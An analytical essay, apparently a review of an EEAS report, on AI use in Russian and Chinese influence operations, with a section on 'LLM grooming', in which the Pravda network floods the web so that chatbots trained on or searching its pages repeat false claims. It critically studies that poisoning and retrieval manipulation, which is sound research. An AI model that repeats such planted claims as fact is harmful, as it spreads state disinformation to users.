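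The EEAS doesn't break the AI cases down by country. It attributed 6% of all incidents to China, which is at most 35, so even if all of those involved AI, at least 112 of the 147 AI cases were either Russian or unattributed. A breakdown by country also wouldn't show whose AI each operation used. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) argues that Russia is using Chinese AI to spread lies about the war.

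### Russian operations: cloned voices and AI articles

Operation Overload produced more than 700 videos in 2025, or about two a day, with peaks of 20. Many imitated established news outlets. One set of fake accounts on X or Bluesky posted the videos, and a second set reposted them. Nearly half of the impersonation videos targeted Moldova or Armenia. For smaller events, the operators could release a video within 24 to 48 hours. Voice cloning probably helped, since they didn't have to find a speaker or a suitable recording.

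The EEAS considers these videos easy to recognise as fakes and reports little engagement with them. But ordinary viewers may not be the only intended audience. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Overload has flooded analysts with requests to debunk its material. If the operators want to waste fact-checkers' time, a video can succeed with hardly any viewers, and likes and shares would not measure that success.

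RRN is the main outlet in a group of about five fake media brands run by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU sanctions. The group published around 15 articles a week, far fewer than DCWeekly's 90 or more a day. AI generated many of them, and people affiliated with a Moscow university wrote others. A couple of human writers could produce that many articles, so AI may have saved the agency some wages but can't have made much difference to how much it published. The EEAS found mostly inflated engagement numbers, with slight organic engagement in very rare cases.

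AI text may be more useful in comments, where operators need many short, slightly different messages. TikTok removed more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that were active around Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. The EEAS describes their comments as similar in theme and "potentially AI-generated", but the evidence doesn't confirm that AI was used.

### Is Portal Kombat writing for chatbots?

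Portal Kombat published about 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites in 2025. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network aggregates material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It therefore needs automatic copying and translation more than a model that can write. At the end of 2024 it registered 26 new subdomains, including some for the Basque Country and Republika Srpska in Bosnia. The EEAS doubts that the network can reach these communities.

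One suspicion is that Pravda publishes so much for so few readers because the articles are meant for chatbots. This tactic is called "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on. Developers train models on text from the web, so a claim that appears on enough pages might affect what a model later says. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question, and they may summarise a Pravda article if the search returns one. A new article can affect answers this way as soon as a search engine has indexed it, without any training.

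Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in another 48% and gave inconclusive answers in 18%. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* suggests that the claims may also reach chatbots indirectly, because Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia.

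As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, who told a Moscow conference that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan's known role is in Storm-1516's websites, so his remark shows that someone in the wider Russian effort had the idea, but not why Portal Kombat publishes what it does.

Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in April 2025. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

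All 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for "data voids": when reliable sources don't cover a topic, a chatbot uses whatever it can find. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts.

This seems too strict a test. An operator who invents a story also creates the data void around it, because no reliable outlet has written about something that never happened. An operation that publishes 10,000 articles a day can become the only source on many obscure subjects. Lawfare distinguishes false stories that end up in chatbots' sources by accident from those placed there deliberately, but both can exploit the same gap. Alyukov and colleagues do acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose.

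The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot gave 104 of the answers and cited the Pravda network in nearly a third of them, which accounts for almost all the Pravda citations. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it cited the network rarely, if at all, so those answers probably didn't come from Pravda pages it had just looked up and cited. The claims may have been in its training data, or it may have repeated the premise of the question. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

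Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also say NewsGuard mixed up repeating a claim with flagging it as false. That last objection is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which has a separate category for answers that identified the disinformation. The choice of prompts could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%, and neither number measures how often ordinary users see such claims.

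Chatbots have changed a lot since these tests. In an informal check in November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts, and both ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false. But Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers were still finding chatbots citing Russian propaganda.

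In the main text of its report, the EEAS writes that Portal Kombat "is suspected of" grooming, which fits the evidence. But in the foreword, Kallas presents grooming as something that is happening, and so does EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's website on disinformation. The EEAS's diagram counts grooming, which is an attack on other people's AI, together with cloned voices and generated articles, so "AI-related" is a rather loose label.

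### Chinese operations: cartoons, impersonation and copied news

The EEAS describes three uses of AI in Chinese operations: making content, hiding its origin, and filling websites that pass off state media as independent news. The evidence is weakest for the third use.

Spamouflage, a China-aligned network of fake and hijacked accounts on more than 50 platforms, posted at least 50 AI-generated cartoons that showed the EU as subordinate to the United States. The EEAS argues that repeatedly posting varied content creates the impression that many people share a view, even when engagement is low. That can only work if people see the posts. Many people could have seen them without reacting, but the EEAS gives no viewing figures to show this.

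Spamouflage's impersonation videos are more worrying. In one common pattern, accounts posing as a dissident publish a video or image with false allegations. Other accounts send it to government bodies in replies, and a third group replies with screenshots and demands action against the dissident. One AI-assisted video showed a dissident accusing the Spanish government and the human rights organisation Safeguard Defenders of corruption and collusion. Earlier versions of the tactic relied on badly edited pictures.

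A video like this could do harm even without a large audience, by damaging the dissident's relationship with a single official or organisation, or by frightening them into silence. Organic engagement is therefore a poor measure of the impact of suppressing critics abroad, which the EEAS treats as a central part of China's activity. The EEAS admits that this impact is hard to assess.

Falsos Amigos is a network of about twelve websites linked to CGTN, China's state-controlled international broadcaster. The social media research company Graphika exposed it in August 2025. The operators used AI to make logos and profile pictures, and to paraphrase and translate CGTN articles, which the sites published as their own. As with DCWeekly, the operators carelessly left evidence that they had used AI. Several browser-tab icons had the image generator's prompts in their file names, and error messages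 from AI tools appeared on the sites. The sites' Facebook pages had thousands of followers but hardly any interaction on individual posts.

Paperwall, which a Chinese public relations firm uses to distribute state content, added 108 domains in 2025 and reached 40 new countries and 15 new languages. This is the largest expansion in the EEAS's section on Chinese AI use, but it may not have involved generative AI. Many of the new sites carried articles translated from Russian media within hours of publication. The translations were poor and still contained bits of the source text. The EEAS infers automation but finds "no clear evidence" that the operators translated with large language models. Ordinary translation software would explain everything it describes, so Paperwall is mainly evidence that an operation can expand this much without large language models.

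### "Exponentially" and "limited overall impact"

In the foreword, Kallas writes that the use of AI "has increased exponentially". The three shares roughly triple each year, but two intervals are too few to establish a pattern, and the definition changed during that time. The growth also can't continue for long, since another year like the last would bring the share to about 90%.

According to the main text, much of the AI material was low-quality, "resulting in limited overall impact as organic engagement remains low". In the foreword, Kallas describes how much operators use AI, while this passage describes how people respond, so the two don't contradict each other. But someone who reads only the foreword would get a much more alarming picture.

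The EEAS blames the weak response on poor quality. Kallas (2026) offered another explanation when launching the report, in *Keynote speech by HRVP Kaja Kallas at the 2026 Conference*. Kallas said Russia's interference in Moldova failed "because we fought back", with investigations, prison sentences for vote-buying and a communication campaign. Both explanations may be partly right, but better AI could solve only the quality problem and would leave Moldova's defences in place. The EEAS has no comparison that would show how much each explanation accounts for.

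Kallas also said that thousands of AI-powered bots had flooded platforms with deepfakes before Romania's 2024 election, and that Russia could have won without the country's constitutional checks. This may be true, but she gave no source for the bots or the deepfakes in the speech, and the EEAS's incident data can't support the claim because the decisive weeks fall between its samples.

Outside commentary has mostly accepted the EEAS's account. In China Observers' *Europe’s Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, the analyst Konrad Szatters agrees that AI has become routine and that engagement with Spamouflage remains low, but thinks the figures may understate China's activity because so many channels are covert. This assessment relies on the EEAS's own numbers, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

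The EEAS released the report with a public dashboard, the FIMI Explorer, which shows how the channels are connected. According to the EEAS's *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* (2026), the dashboard will get regular updates. In a June 2026 review of its 2025 activities, the EEAS wrote that Russia had used state media, proxies and deepfakes to spread disinformation "at an unprecedented scale". The review gave no new count of AI cases and no measure of impact, and the falling totals for channels and observables don't support the phrase. It added a case from Africa, where foreign and domestic actors used AI-generated content and paid influencers to glorify Burkina Faso's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré. The EEAS doesn't say which of these actors made the AI content.

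### What AI contributed to Storm-1516's audience

Storm-1516 complicates the claim of limited impact. The EEAS cites the operation's AI videos as an example of obvious fakes that get little engagement, but later calls Storm-1516 the only operation in its survey "capable of generating organic engagement and infiltrating authentic public debates". It says the operation's content typically gets between 5,000 and 4 million views.

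The AI videos may have done poorly while other material did well, which would reconcile these statements. This is only a guess, because the EEAS doesn't report views separately for AI-generated and staged videos. The range is also hard to interpret, since its upper end is 800 times its lower end.

Overload and Storm-1516 both clone voices and publish fake videos, but only Storm-1516 gets a substantial response from real people. It did so with far less content, judging by the scales of the EEAS's monthly charts, which run to 16 items for Storm-1516 and 140 for Overload.

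Distribution is a more likely explanation. Overload relies mainly on its own fake accounts, and the EEAS found that a bot network on X that boosted its posts also boosted Spamouflage's, apparently as a service for hire. Storm-1516 increasingly paid influencers, who already have followers. Followers who see a story from a familiar person may share it of their own accord, without ever visiting the fake newspaper that published it.

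The stories and footage also differ. Storm-1516 specialises in scandals about named politicians and has long used actors as witnesses. For Moldova's 2025 election, its operators also obtained polling-station footage offline. Such footage has the same advantages over a deepfake as a hired actor has.

AI probably helped most with the filler, as it did at DCWeekly. In 2025, Storm-1516 created five networks totalling 453 websites for German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. These sites give an influencer something to link to, and replacements are easy to make when a host takes one down. It is still unknown whether they help the stories spread.

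An analyst could compare AI and non-AI videos that had similar distribution if there were a record of how each of Storm-1516's stories performed, whether the video was synthetic or staged, and whether an influencer was paid to share it. The EEAS already records techniques and channels for each incident, so it may have much of this data, apart from reliable figures on real viewers and proof of the payments.
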